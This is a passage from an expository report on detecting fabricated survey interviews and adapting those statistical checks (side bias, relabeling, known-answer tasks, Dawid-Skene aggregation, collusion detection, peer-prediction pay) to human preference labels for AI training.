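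The researchers also tried cluster analysis, which groups interviewers who resemble one another. It treats each interviewer as a point with 32 coordinates, one for each indicator, and measures the straight-line distance between points. The Ward's linkage version starts with every interviewer in a separate group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. The grouping doesn't require assuming whether high or low values of an indicator are suspicious, but someone has to decide how many groups to keep and which to investigate.

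That decision greatly affected the number of suspects. One standard index pointed to two groups, of 68 and 30 interviewers, and another pointed to four, of 42, 26, 25 and 5. The researchers chose four because they expected falsifiers to be a minority, and because the group of five contained the same people that the meta-indicator had flagged at 2 standard deviations. Two groups would have left them with 30 suspects instead of five. A different algorithm, single linkage, also found the three falsifiers but wrongly flagged three honest interviewers.

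Of the 32 indicators, 27 differed in the expected direction, including all 21 from the person interviews. The five exceptions, among them duration and Benford's law, came from the shorter household interviews. Schwanhäuser and colleagues emphasize time because duration had the largest weight in a model that combined all the indicators. But an opposite weight on time per question, a closely related measure, nearly canceled it. Taken one at a time, middle answers and low variation separated the groups better than duration, which ranked sixth. The data included only three falsifiers, so any such ranking is weak evidence.

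The test may also overstate how well the methods work. The investigators had used statistical methods, among others, to find two of the three falsifiers, so the data were likely to contain the kind of fraud that such methods detect. Any falsifier they missed is counted as honest in the results. Response rates, a much simpler measure, might also have raised suspicion. The most prolific falsifier reported a rate of 85.8%, compared with 48.4% for honest interviewers.

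### Asking the respondent

Survey organizations usually check a suspected fabrication with a reinterview. Someone contacts the supposed respondent, asks whether the interview took place and how long it lasted, and repeats a few of the original questions. Organizations typically recontact 5% to 15% of the sample. They find more fabrication if they first use statistics to choose which interviewers to check.

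DeMatteis and colleagues report two direct comparisons of focused and random checks. In 1997, Catherine Hood and John Bushery scored interviewers on the US National Health Interview Survey using four signs of avoided work, such as short interviews and missing phone numbers. For each sign, they took the interviewer's rate and subtracted the rate that census data predicted for the area. They then standardized the differences and added them up, much as the meta-indicator does. Checks on 83 interviewers with high scores caught three falsifiers, or 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for random checks. Two years later, Krejsa, Davis and Hill reported that focused checks of 1,737 cases found ten falsifiers, while random checks of 1,706 cases found one. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large in favor of focused checks would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

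These gains may be larger than most surveys can expect. Other researchers estimated that using a statistical model to choose which cases to check in the Current Population Survey, the main US employment survey, would find 1.7 to 2.3 times as many falsified cases as the existing design. Focused checks also find only the falsifiers who behave as the indicators assume. Many organizations therefore keep some random checks, which can reveal other kinds of cheating and give a fairer estimate of how common cheating is.

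Respondents can be wrong about whether they were interviewed. In a 1969 study by Mathew Hauck, 14 of 100 people whom nobody had interviewed said that they had been. Real respondents may also forget the visit, which can make an honest interviewer look dishonest. Calling several respondents is much safer than calling one. If 14% of people wrongly confirm an interview, independently of one another, three calls about invented interviews would all produce false confirmations only about 0.3% of the time. Many organizations make the calls from a central office because a supervisor may be part of the fraud.

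Recordings and location data can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a respondent's memory. A recording may contain clicks but no voices, or the same "respondent" in several interviews. Recording also seems to deter cheating. Olbrich's dissertation on interviewer behavior used detailed time records to show that recording substantially reduced errors that were likely deliberate. During preparations for the 2010 US census, location data revealed that workers had logged supposed visits to six or more homes from a single spot, such as a coffee shop. These signs can have innocent explanations, and a recording may lack voices because something covered the laptop's microphone.

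Reinterviews also provide most of the older estimates of how common falsification is. In surveys that the US Census Bureau ran between 1982 and 1987, the rate ranged from 0.4% to 6.5% across surveys. Reinterviews confirmed 83% of suspected cases, and most of these were complete inventions. Schwanhäuser collected reports from around the world, and most of the rates ranged from under 1% to 10%. The job vacancy survey was an exception, with 16.4% to 28% of interviews partly falsified. These figures exclude undetected fraud, and organizations that look harder will tend to report higher rates.

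The highest falsification rates tend to come from surveys with few interviewers and no limit on how many interviews each can do. A limit restricts the damage a falsifier can do, though it doesn't help detect one. In the refugee survey, one interviewer accounted for 6% of all person interviews.

### Interviewers who invent only part of an interview

An interviewer can also meet the respondent, ask some of the questions and invent the rest. The invented answers are then harder to detect because they are mixed with real ones. De Haas and Winker (2014), in *Identification of partial falsifications in survey data*, found that their detection method lost power as the share of invented data fell.

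Schwanhäuser tested 20 methods on an annual German survey that asks the same households about work and welfare. Two of its interviewers had skipped questions, invented answers and steered respondents toward certain replies. They did this for years, and the survey organization caught them only after it tightened its checks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the survey limited each interviewer's workload, their 814 person interviews made up only 0.71% of those collected over nine years.

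In the last of those years, Schwanhäuser ranked 225 interviewers from most to least suspicious by the average of five indicators. One of the two falsifiers ranked first. The other ranked 220th, among the least suspicious, because this person left many questions unanswered and seldom chose middle answers, while the indicators assume falsifiers do the opposite. Four kinds of cluster analysis put this second falsifier in a small, unusual group but missed the first.

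A method called isolation forest did better. It repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate each interview from all the others. Unusual interviews take fewer splits, whatever makes them unusual. When Schwanhäuser applied it to the five indicators, both falsifiers were among the most suspicious 5% of interviewers, along with about ten honest colleagues. A search for nearly identical interviews gave a similar result.

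Seven of the 20 methods flagged one falsifier, and ten flagged the other. Twenty-nine honest interviewers were each flagged by at least three methods, but only four were flagged by six or more. Requiring six flags would therefore have caught both falsifiers with four false alarms, though nobody could have known in advance to choose six.

Comparing each respondent's answers from one year to the next worked badly as a way to catch falsifiers. Many researchers had expected it to be easy, because a falsifier would not remember what a respondent had said a year earlier. But the two interviewers seem to have cheated a little more each year, so their data showed no sudden break. In most of the earlier years, the indicators flagged neither of them.

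A checker can look directly for gradual change in an interviewer's answers. In *Detecting Interviewer Fraud Using Multilevel Models*, Olbrich, Kosyakova and colleagues (2024) distinguish four types of falsifier: those who cheat steadily with little effort, those who cheat steadily with more effort, those who learn as they go and those who start suddenly. Their models estimate the typical level of each interviewer's answers, how much the answers vary and whether they drift during the fieldwork. A falsifier who learns might produce a trend in the answers, while a steady one might produce an unusual level or spread.

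Similar models helped in a case where outsiders wanted a particular result. This is the closest survey parallel to poisoned labels. A television survey in India affected how much channels could charge for advertising. According to DeMatteis and colleagues, people contacted or threatened interviewers to get them to persuade households to leave the television on a certain channel when nobody was watching. The survey organization modeled viewing of that channel, grouping households by interviewer and adjusting for who lived in them. A few interviewers stood out, and an investigation confirmed problems with their households. The analysts had a large advantage because they already suspected a specific channel.

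### Training a detector on known fakes

Researchers can also use machine learning instead of choosing indicators and thresholds by hand. In a 2012 study by Benjamin Birnbaum and colleagues, summarized by DeMatteis and colleagues, five algorithms detected invented interviews with at least 80% accuracy. This held even when the researchers told the people inventing the data how the algorithms would work, which suggests that real answers are hard to imitate even with that knowledge. But the data contained far more fakes than most surveys do, up to 37% in at least one case. When fakes are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of honest interviews can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

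Schwanhäuser examined whether a detector trained on one set of fakes can recognize others. The study used 14 algorithms and 11 standardized indicators, with data from the refugee survey and from an experiment at the University of Giessen. When the training and test interviews came from the same survey, several algorithms worked well, especially those based on decision trees. For the refugee survey, this test was fairly easy because the same three falsifiers produced the fakes for both training and testing, so an algorithm could learn their habits. With the experimental data, Schwanhäuser also kept each interviewer's work entirely in either the training set or the test set, and several algorithms still did well.

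The algorithms performed much worse when they were trained on the experiment and tested on the refugee survey. None of the 14 could precisely identify the fakes there. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and people who invent answers because a researcher asks them to may not behave like people who do it for money. An organization therefore needs confirmed fakes from its own survey to train such a detector, and in a new survey it has to find the first ones another way.

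## Applying the survey tests to preference labels

Someone who fabricates a survey interview may have to invent hundreds of answers, but a labeler only has to pick the better response and perhaps rate how much better it is. A single invented choice between A and B looks like a genuine one, so a checker has to combine many labels from the same person.

Unlike interviewers, labelers record their own opinions, so a checker has no respondent to phone. But a labeling platform can decide who judges which pair, swap the sides on the screen and give the same pair to several people, which survey organizations can rarely do. Most of the survey tests work on preference labels only if the platform does these things.

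### What each indicator becomes

The table adapts the main survey indicators to preference labels. "Analogy" means that an indicator's use here is inferred from how survey falsifiers behave and is not supported by a test on preference labels.

| In invented interviews | In invented preference labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More first options from a list | One side of the screen chosen too often | Tests on four sets of pairwise choices |
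| Fewer answers that lead to follow-up questions | Fewer choices that require a written reason | Analogy; one rating study treated few comments as a flag |
| Fewer questions left unanswered | Fewer skipped tasks and ties | Analogy |
| Shorter duration | Less time than the texts take to read | Analogy; one rating study treated short times as a flag |
| Middle answers, small spread | Strength ratings that hardly vary | Analogy |
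| Stereotyped answers | Choices that length or formatting predicts too well | Analogy |
| Poor fit to Benford's law | Almost no counterpart | None |

In *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, Buchholz and Latorre (2011) drew on 127 tests in which paid online workers compared synthetic voices. They found that at least one kind of cheating became more common over time when nobody acted against it, and that excluding the cheaters improved the results.

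**Choosing one side.** A labeler who doesn't read the answers can keep clicking in the same place. If the platform puts each answer on the left or right at random, an honest labeler should choose the left one about half the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human judgments about advertising in chatbot answers, randomizes the sides and also shuffles the tasks. To run the test, the lab needs the display order as well as the label, and a file that lists only the chosen and rejected answers doesn't include that order.

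The test is cheap because nobody has to judge a pair twice. Over 100 labels, an honest labeler's share of left choices has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a share of 70% is 4 standard deviations too high. Someone who works honestly on 90% of the tasks and clicks left on the rest would have a share of about 55%, which takes 900 labels to stand out by 3 standard deviations. Honest people may also lean slightly to one side, so their colleagues' average is a safer reference than 50%. A falsifier can evade this test by varying the side. Strict alternation would still show up in a search for repeated patterns, which *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) recommends along with a check for random guessing.

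Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, developed a more refined version. Their model splits each choice into four parts:

choice = left item's score − right item's score + labeler's side habit + noise

Most labelers should have a side habit of zero, but it is hard to decide how far from zero is suspicious. The method gives every labeler a decoy variable, which has the same correlations with the rest of the data as the real variable but no effect on the choices. It flags a labeler only if the real variable enters the model well before the decoy. The number of decoys that enter before the real variables indicates how many flags are likely to be false, and the researchers aimed for 10% of flags to be false. In simulations with 150 labelers, 50 of whom had a side habit, the method found 48 to 50 of them on average,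 and 10% to 13% of its flags were false.

On real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 people who judged which of two photographs showed someone older, and 6 of 346 who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Two of the text labelers had chosen left six times out of six, so a simple limit on the share of left choices would have treated them alike. The method flagged the one who matched the overall ranking on only three of the six pairs, but not the one who matched it on five. Six votes are weak evidence against anyone, and in a comparison of colleges the method flagged a person who had cast only one. The datasets contained no confirmed cheats, so nobody knows how many of these flags were correct.

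The interface can partly explain why some annotators always choose the same side. In a set of image comparisons, every annotator the method flagged for this had always chosen the left. Xu and colleagues checked the platform and found that left was selected by default, so people could submit a label without choosing anything.

**Avoiding written reasons.** A labeler who fabricates labels might avoid options that require writing. For example, if the platform asks for a reason only after "much better", they have a motive to mark "slightly better" every time. A checker could compare how often each labeler picks the options that create extra work.

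A platform can also decide for itself which labels need a written reason, so that labelers can't avoid the request by choosing a particular answer and a checker has reasons to read. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a vendor-run project that required a written reason for 28% of its labels. The project removed people who repeatedly wrote poor reasons, pasted them or seemed to have used AI, and it removed more than 350 labelers in all for failing several checks. But it asked for the reasons in English even from people who labeled in Hindi or French, so some of them may have written poor reasons for good labels.

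**Skipping too little.** A labeler who doesn't read the pairs won't find any too hard to judge, so they have little reason to skip a task or mark a tie. But someone in a hurry could also mark everything as a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study in which 87 people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, 18% of the labels were ties. A labeler whose rate is far above or below the usual one would be worth checking.

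**Working too fast.** *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how harmful people find AI-generated images, flagged raters for review if they finished in under 20 minutes. Reviewers then looked for times under about 10 to 15 seconds on single items, interrupted by an occasional long pause. Preference tasks allow a better test because the word count of each pair is available. At 240 words a minute, two 200-word answers take 100 seconds to read. An honest labeler should spend more time on longer answers, while a falsifier who leaves every task open for two minutes would not.

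**Unvaried strength ratings.** A labeler who marks "slightly better" on every pair is easy to notice, but a falsifier can easily avoid this by varying the ratings. Putting the strong ratings on the right pairs is harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 74% of the pairs they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". If this holds generally, honest strength ratings would predict which choices people repeat, and invented ones would not. However, the sample is small, and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

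**Stereotyped choices.** A labeler who invents choices may fall back on a stereotype of a good answer, such as a long one with many headings. A checker can predict choices from these features and look for labelers who are too predictable. Ordinary choices are also partly predictable. In the same study, headings and length were the two strongest predictors, and a model based on length, format and quality correctly predicted 67% of clear preferences, compared with 55% for always guessing the more popular kind of answer. A labeler whose choices such a model predicted 95% of the time would look very unusual.

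**Benford's law** concerns the first digits of numbers, and a choice between two answers contains no number. A five-point strength rating does, but its digit can only be one of the five options, so there is no reason to expect the ratings to follow the law. Platforms record some numbers that might follow it, such as the seconds spent on each task, but a clock produces these, so they don't show whether the labeler invented the choice. The test might work on hours that labelers enter on their own timesheets, but it would detect false timesheets rather than fabricated labels. The survey indicator for round numbers also lacks suitable numbers to test, and the one for missing phone numbers doesn't apply because preference labeling has no survey respondent.

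The German refugee survey had confirmed falsifiers among its ordinary paid staff, so indicators could be tested against them. None of these studies offers such a test, and it is unknown how many fabricated labels any of the indicators would catch at a vendor.

### Why tasks must be assigned at random

Nearly all of these tests compare labelers with their colleagues, which is fair only if they do comparable work. An honest labeler who receives coding prompts will often choose the longer answer because it is more complete, while an honest labeler who receives casual chat will often find the longer answer tedious. When the two are compared, the first will look like someone who chooses answers just because they are longer.

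Such differences can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each pair contained one answer written with access to stored facts about the participant and one written without. Under the standard instructions, participants preferred the personalized answer in 48% of pairs written by Claude but only 31% of those written by Gemini. A labeler who saw only Gemini pairs would seem to dislike personalization much more than one who saw only Claude pairs.

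Assigning tasks at random solves this problem because every labeler gets roughly the same mix, and a checker can calculate how much labelers should differ by chance. A platform's software can do this at almost no cost.

Tasks can't be assigned at random across all labelers, since someone who reads only French can't judge answers in Hindi. The platform can randomize within groups of people who can do the same work, and the checker can compare labelers only within their group. The queues in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, each with 500 labelers from one country and language, would suit this well. The labels compared should also come from the same weeks, because the lab's model changes between batches. Letting people choose or freely skip tasks undoes the randomization, since someone who skips the hard pairs ends up with an easier set.

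Without random assignment, a checker has to adjust for differences between tasks afterwards. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. *SciArena* (2025) uses the same test for answers to scientific questions. The test adjusts for which models a user saw, but not for the prompts, which Chatbot Arena users write themselves.

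Adjustment can also hide fraud. Schwanhäuser and colleagues chose not to adjust for region, because doing so might have made falsifiers who worked together in one region look normal. A lab that adjusts for a labeler's team or office takes the same risk.

### Blind relabeling in place of the reinterview

To check a suspected labeler, a lab can have a second person judge the same prompts and answers without seeing the original labels. The second person shouldn't know whose work they are checking or that anyone is under suspicion, so the platform should reshuffle which answer appears on which side and mix in pairs from labelers nobody suspects.

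Relabeling gives weaker evidence than a reinterview. A respondent who denies having been interviewed directly contradicts the record, but honest labelers often disagree about which answer is better. A second labeler's disagreement therefore can't show that a particular label is false, so the checker has to rely on a low rate of agreement over many pairs.

*Chatbot Arena* gives an idea of normal agreement rates and of how long relabeling takes. Graduate students relabeled samples of 160 comparisons, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the site's users on 73% to 83% of them, and with one another on 79% to 90%. Each judgment took three to five minutes, or 8 to 13 hours for 160. The paper attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Low agreement can therefore also come from careless judgments.

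A cheaper option is to give labelers some of their own pairs again without telling them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two methods using a simple model. A labeler judges a share η of the pairs properly and flips a coin on the rest. The expected agreement is:

- with an expert: ½ + ½ × c × η
- with the labeler's own earlier choice: ½ + ½ × (1 − δ) × η

Here c measures how strongly the labeler's and the expert's preferences agree, and δ measures how unstable a careful labeler's choices are. A δ of 0 means careful labelers always make the same choice when they see a pair again, and a δ of 1 means their second choice matches the first only as often as a coin flip would. If 1 − δ is larger than c, repeated pairs give more information about η than the same number of expert checks.

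Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, which would favor repeated pairs, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* casts some doubt on this. When its participants judged pairs again after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time overall. If they all judged carefully, 1 − δ was only 0.36, and an expert who agreed with them on more than 68% of pairs would have been a better check than the repeats. The true value of 1 − δ may be a little higher, because a switch to a tie counted as a change.

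Like other consistency checks, repeated pairs miss a labeler who always picks the longer answer. A lab also can't add the test to old data. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, the more widely used preference datasets rarely contain two labels from the same person on the same item.

### How many shared pairs a test needs

Suppose that honest labelers agree with a colleague on 72% of pairs, close to the lowest rate in *Chatbot Arena*, and that a random clicker agrees on 50%. Over 100 shared pairs, the standard deviation of an honest labeler's agreement rate is

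√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

An annotator who clicks at random falls 22 points below the honest rate, which is about 4.9 standard deviations. A hundred pairs are plenty to detect someone who invents every label.

It is much harder to detect someone who invents a tenth of their labels. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 50%, or 69.8%, only 2.2 points below the honest rate. For that gap to equal three standard deviations, the number of shared pairs must be

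n = 0.72 × 0.28 × (3 / 0.022)², or about 3,750.

Halving the share of invented labels halves the gap and quadruples the number of pairs.

| Share of labels invented | Expected agreement | Shared pairs for a gap of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0% | 38 |
| 50% | 61.0% | 150 |
| 25% | 66.5% | 600 |
| 10% | 69.8% | 3,750 |
| 5% | 70.9% | 15,000 |

These numbers are optimistic. A checker who flags every labeler at least three standard deviations below the honest rate would catch only about half of those who invent a tenth of their labels, because the other half would land above the cutoff by chance. Catching 95% of them would take about 9,000 pairs. Even 3,750 judgments, at three to five minutes each, would take 190 to 310 hours per labeler.

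Many labelers never do that much work. The median labeler in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* made 67 comparisons. If another labeler had also judged all 67 pairs, the first would be expected to stand out by three standard deviations only if they had invented about three quarters or more of their labels.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve, even one that used the true probability of every choice. On three of four preference datasets, reducing this error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked labels per labeler. They point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

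The fourth dataset needed far fewer pairs because most of its pairs have a clear winner. A lab could save money by checking easy pairs. If honest labelers agree on 90% of them, detecting someone who invents a tenth of their labels takes about 500 pairs instead of 3,750. But this estimate assumes that people invent labels for easy and hard pairs equally often. A check on easy pairs would miss the labelers Xu and colleagues describe, who choose normally when the difference is obvious and click one side when they are tired or the pair is confusing.

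Some projects set a minimum overlap before they score anyone. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) scored a labeler only if they shared at least 50 judgments with each of at least five others, which makes at least 250 comparisons in total. In the 72% example, 250 comparisons would be enough to detect someone who invents about 40% of their labels. But the average kappa in this dataset was 0.12, which corresponds to 56% agreement on an evenly split two-way choice. At that level of agreement, 250 comparisons are too few to detect even someone who clicks entirely at random.

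### Why a flag is not grounds for dismissal

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 labelers, 20 of them (2%) fabricate labels, and the test flags 95% of the fabricators, which is probably generous. Suppose it also flags 2.1% of honest labelers, the rate at which Schwanhäuser and colleagues wrongly flagged honest interviewers. The test would then flag 19 fabricators (20 × 0.95) and about 21 honest labelers (980 × 0.021), so more than half of the people flagged would be honest.

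The 2.1% false-positive rate comes from a test that flagged two of 95 honest interviewers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 7%. At 7%, the test would flag 69 honest labelers along with the 19 fabricators.

A trial on real preference votes gave a less favorable result. *Chatbot Arena* tested its method on 25 normal users and 25 anomalous ones, whom the researchers had identified from their prompts (one had typed "hi" 100 times). At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. The paper gives a true positive rate of 90%, but this seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 out of 14. The method found 13 of the 25 anomalous users, or 52%. At these rates, it would correctly flag about 10 of the 1,000 labelers and wrongly flag about 39.

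A stricter threshold reduces the number of accounts flagged by chance. *3D Arena* (2025), which collects votes on computer-generated 3D objects, flags users only if chance would produce such a large departure from the majority less than once in 100,000 cases. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, while chance alone would account for fewer than one. Some of the 31 could still be honest people with unusual taste, who disagree with the majority as consistently as a cheat does. The stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of shared pairs needed to detect a given falsifier.

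If the vendor dismissed all 40 flagged labelers in the example, it would fire 21 honest people to get rid of 19 fabricators. It would do better to use the flags to decide whose work to check. Relabeling 100 pairs from each of the 40 takes 4,000 judgments, while doing the same for the whole workforce takes 100,000. With a cutoff at 61% agreement, halfway between the honest rate and the random clicker's, fewer than 2% of random clickers would pass and fewer than 1% of honest labelers would fail, so nearly all of the 21 would be cleared.

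This calculation assumes the relabeling is independent of the first test. If the first test flagged people for disagreeing with their colleagues, an honest labeler with unusual taste would probably fail the relabeling too. Almost everyone who invents only a tenth of their labels would also pass the cutoff, since they agree with colleagues 69.8% of the time.

A person can also review the flagged work. *Whose View of Safety?* flagged raters who showed any of five signs, including short total time, fewer than two comments and more than 35 answers of "not harmful". The attention checks all used harmless images, so someone who marked everything as harmless would have passed them. Reviewers then read each flagged rater's submissions before deciding whether to keep the data. They could excuse a wrong answer on an attention check if the rater had marked "unsure" or explained the choice, and they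 could keep a rater's data if the comments were thoughtful.

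## Agreement between labelers, copying and collusion

Agreement tests flag labelers who rarely match their colleagues. This works only if labelers judge separately. Two people who share their answers agree more often than honest labelers do, so they score unusually well on agreement tests. To catch them, a checker needs some answers from another source or a way to recognize agreement that is too high.

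### Known-answer tasks

A known-answer task is mixed in with ordinary work and has a correct label that the checker already knows. Most preference tasks have no correct label, but a few have an answer that nearly everyone would give. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two conditions for using these tasks as checks. The answer should be close to certain, because a labeler's choice on a task where people split evenly doesn't show whether the labeler was paying attention. The task should also look like ordinary work, so that labelers treat it the same way.

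A reward model estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and the tasks where this is furthest from 50% become candidates for checking labelers. On most of six datasets of human preferences, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of tasks where it was most confident. It is still worth having experts screen the candidates, because a labeler shouldn't fail a check over a task the model got wrong.

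Liu, Cai and colleagues then tested two kinds of check on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. One kind was a real preference task chosen by the reward model. The other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". They compared accuracy on the remaining tasks between people who passed every check and people who missed at least one. The gap was larger when the checks were real preference tasks, probably because an instruction is easy to spot, so a person can obey it and still skim everything else. With only 90 people, the size of the difference is uncertain.

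Known-answer tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed to detect invented labels. If honest labelers get 95% of these tasks right, someone who invents a tenth of their labels would get 90.5% right, and that gap would equal three standard deviations after about 210 tasks. Detecting the same labeler through agreement with colleagues would take about 3,750 shared tasks if honest colleagues agreed on only 72% of them.

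The saving disappears if labelers can recognize the checks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a platform with only a small pool of known-answer tasks has to repeat them, and workers start to flag them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) describes an attack in which a group of workers uses the limited size of the pool to infer which tasks are checks.

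In a simple version of the attack, labelers share lists of the tasks they received. Suppose a platform uses 100 known-answer tasks as checks and gives each labeler 20 of them at random, while each ordinary task goes to at most two people. Any task that reaches three members of a group must then be a check. Ten labelers would identify about 32 of the 100 checks this way, and thirty would identify about 96. They could answer those correctly and make up the rest of their labels.

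A platform can defend itself by retiring each check after two or three uses, if it has a steady supply of new ones. The reward-model method helps because it draws checks from the same data the lab is paying people to label. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of checks, or up to a hundred, to assess a labeler.

If the platform pays a bonus for getting enough checks right, a labeler who would pass comfortably has a reason to work less carefully, until passing is only fairly likely. This makes extra checks less useful. If effort were fixed, the element of luck in who passes would shrink exponentially as the platform added checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when labelers adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 reduces it by a little more than half. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and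 colleagues find that pay that rises steadily with the score works better than a single bonus. The company's loss from imperfect monitoring then falls in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to about a quarter.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

A checker who doesn't know the correct answers can still estimate each labeler's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for errors in patient records. Their model assumes that each task has an unobserved true label and that each labeler has fixed error rates. For a choice between A and B, these are the probability of marking B when the truth is A and the probability of marking A when the truth is B.

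If the error rates were known, the true labels would follow from Bayes' rule:

P(truth is A, given the labels) ∝ P(A) × the product, over labelers, of P(their label, if the truth is A)

If the true labels were known, a checker could count each labeler's errors. Since neither the true labels nor the error rates are known, the method guesses one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, describes the same two alternating steps. Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure, though it can settle on a local optimum, so the starting guess matters.

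Suppose four labelers choose between A and B on five tasks. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume each labeler has a single accuracy, and A and B are equally likely to be right. For each task, the starting guess for the probability that A is right is the share of labelers who chose A.

| Task | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Labeler 4 | Start: chance of A | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
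| 1 | A | A | A | B | 75% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 2% | under 1% |
| 3 | A | A | B | B | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | 100% | 99% | over 99% |

In round 1, each labeler's estimated accuracy is the average starting probability of their choices. For labeler 1, the average of 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 1 and 1 is 80%. Labelers 2 and 3 also get 80%, and labeler 4 gets 60%. Each vote then multiplies the odds for the chosen answer by accuracy / (1 − accuracy), which is 4 at 80% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%. On task 3, the two votes for A are worth 4 × 4 = 16 and the two for B are worth 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the chance of A is 16/22, or 73%.

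Round 2 repeats both steps with the new probabilities. Estimated accuracy rises to 93% for labelers 1 and 2 and to 84% for labeler 3, but falls to 46% for labeler 4, slightly worse than a coin flip. A vote from labeler 4 is now weak evidence against the answer that labeler chose. Task 3 began as a tie, but the method now assigns a 98% probability that A is right.

Labelers 1 and 2 made the same choice on every task, and the method treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy. It would have done the same if labeler 2 had copied labeler 1. Removing labeler 2's column and running two rounds of the same calculation changes the likely answer on task 3 to B, with a probability of 74%, so a single copier can reverse the result.

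For preferences, the model's "true label" can only mean the choice that most careful labelers would make. An honest labeler with unusual taste therefore gets a high error rate, just as a careless one does.

### How a colluding bloc takes over

The method assumes that honest labelers' errors are independent given the true label, and that honest labelers do better than chance (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*). Without the second assumption, the collected labels can't distinguish the true answers from their opposites, because the same labels would be just as likely if every true label were reversed and every accuracy of 80% became 20%.

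Copying and collusion break the first premise. Suppose nine labelers judge many tasks. Five are honest and pick the right answer 75% of the time. The other four flip one coin for each task and all report the result. Under a simple majority vote, these four need only one honest labeler to agree with them, so the winning label matches their coin flip on 88% of the tasks.

The Dawid-Skene method does worse than the majority vote here. Starting from vote shares, it estimates the colluders' accuracy at 72% and the honest labelers' at 61%, because each colluder always has three others agreeing with them. At those accuracies, the four colluders' votes multiply the odds of their answer by about 46, while five honest votes multiply the odds of theirs by less than 10. The colluders' answer therefore wins every task, even when all five honest labelers oppose it. Further rounds widen the gap until the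 method rates the colluders as nearly perfect and the honest labelers as no better than chance.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated groups of colluders who all gave the same randomly drawn label, and raised the share of labels from harmful workers to half. A weighted vote that corrects for uneven participation performed better than a simple majority, and its advantage was larger against colluders than against independent spammers. However, the simulated colluders answered every task, and real ones could skip some.

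The bloc does show up in the agreement rates, which no set of accuracies can explain. Under the simple model, two labelers with accuracies a and b should agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the tasks. The colluders always agree with one another, which fits only if their accuracy is 100%. At that accuracy, they should agree with an honest labeler 75% of the time, but they do so only 50% of the time.

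Traganitis and Giannakis use this kind of mismatch to sort labelers into two groups, one whose agreement rates fit the model and one whose rates do not. With two answer options, their method requires more than four honest labelers. Deciding which group is honest also requires either one trusted labeler or the assumption that most labelers are honest. The method assumes that colluders don't see honest labelers' answers, so it is not designed for people who copy them.

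*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes further and argues that collusion is impossible to detect without some true labels. This holds if the bloc might be the majority, because the honest labelers would then look like the outliers, but it is too strong if a checker can safely assume an honest majority. A few known-answer tasks would expose the bloc in the example, which would get only half of them right. They would not expose a bloc that judges honestly except on one chosen topic, unless some of them covered that topic.

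### Paying labelers by comparing their reports

Peer prediction is a payment method meant to remove the motive for false labels. Each labeler's pay depends on how their reports compare with other people's, so nobody has to know the right answer. The payments are designed so that a labeler who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too. This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but the guarantee doesn't cover labelers who change strategy together.

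Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, study how large a group must be to profit. In their example, 100 workers each judge something as high or low, and two thirds of honest judgments are high. A worker who sees high expects a colleague to see high with probability 80%. A worker who sees low expects a colleague to see low with probability 60%. The mechanism treats each report as the matching forecast and pays

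2 × q(colleague's report) − (q(high)² + q(low)²),

where q is the probability in the forecast. The rule gives these payments:

| Worker reports | Colleague reports high | Colleague reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Low | 0.28 | 0.68 |

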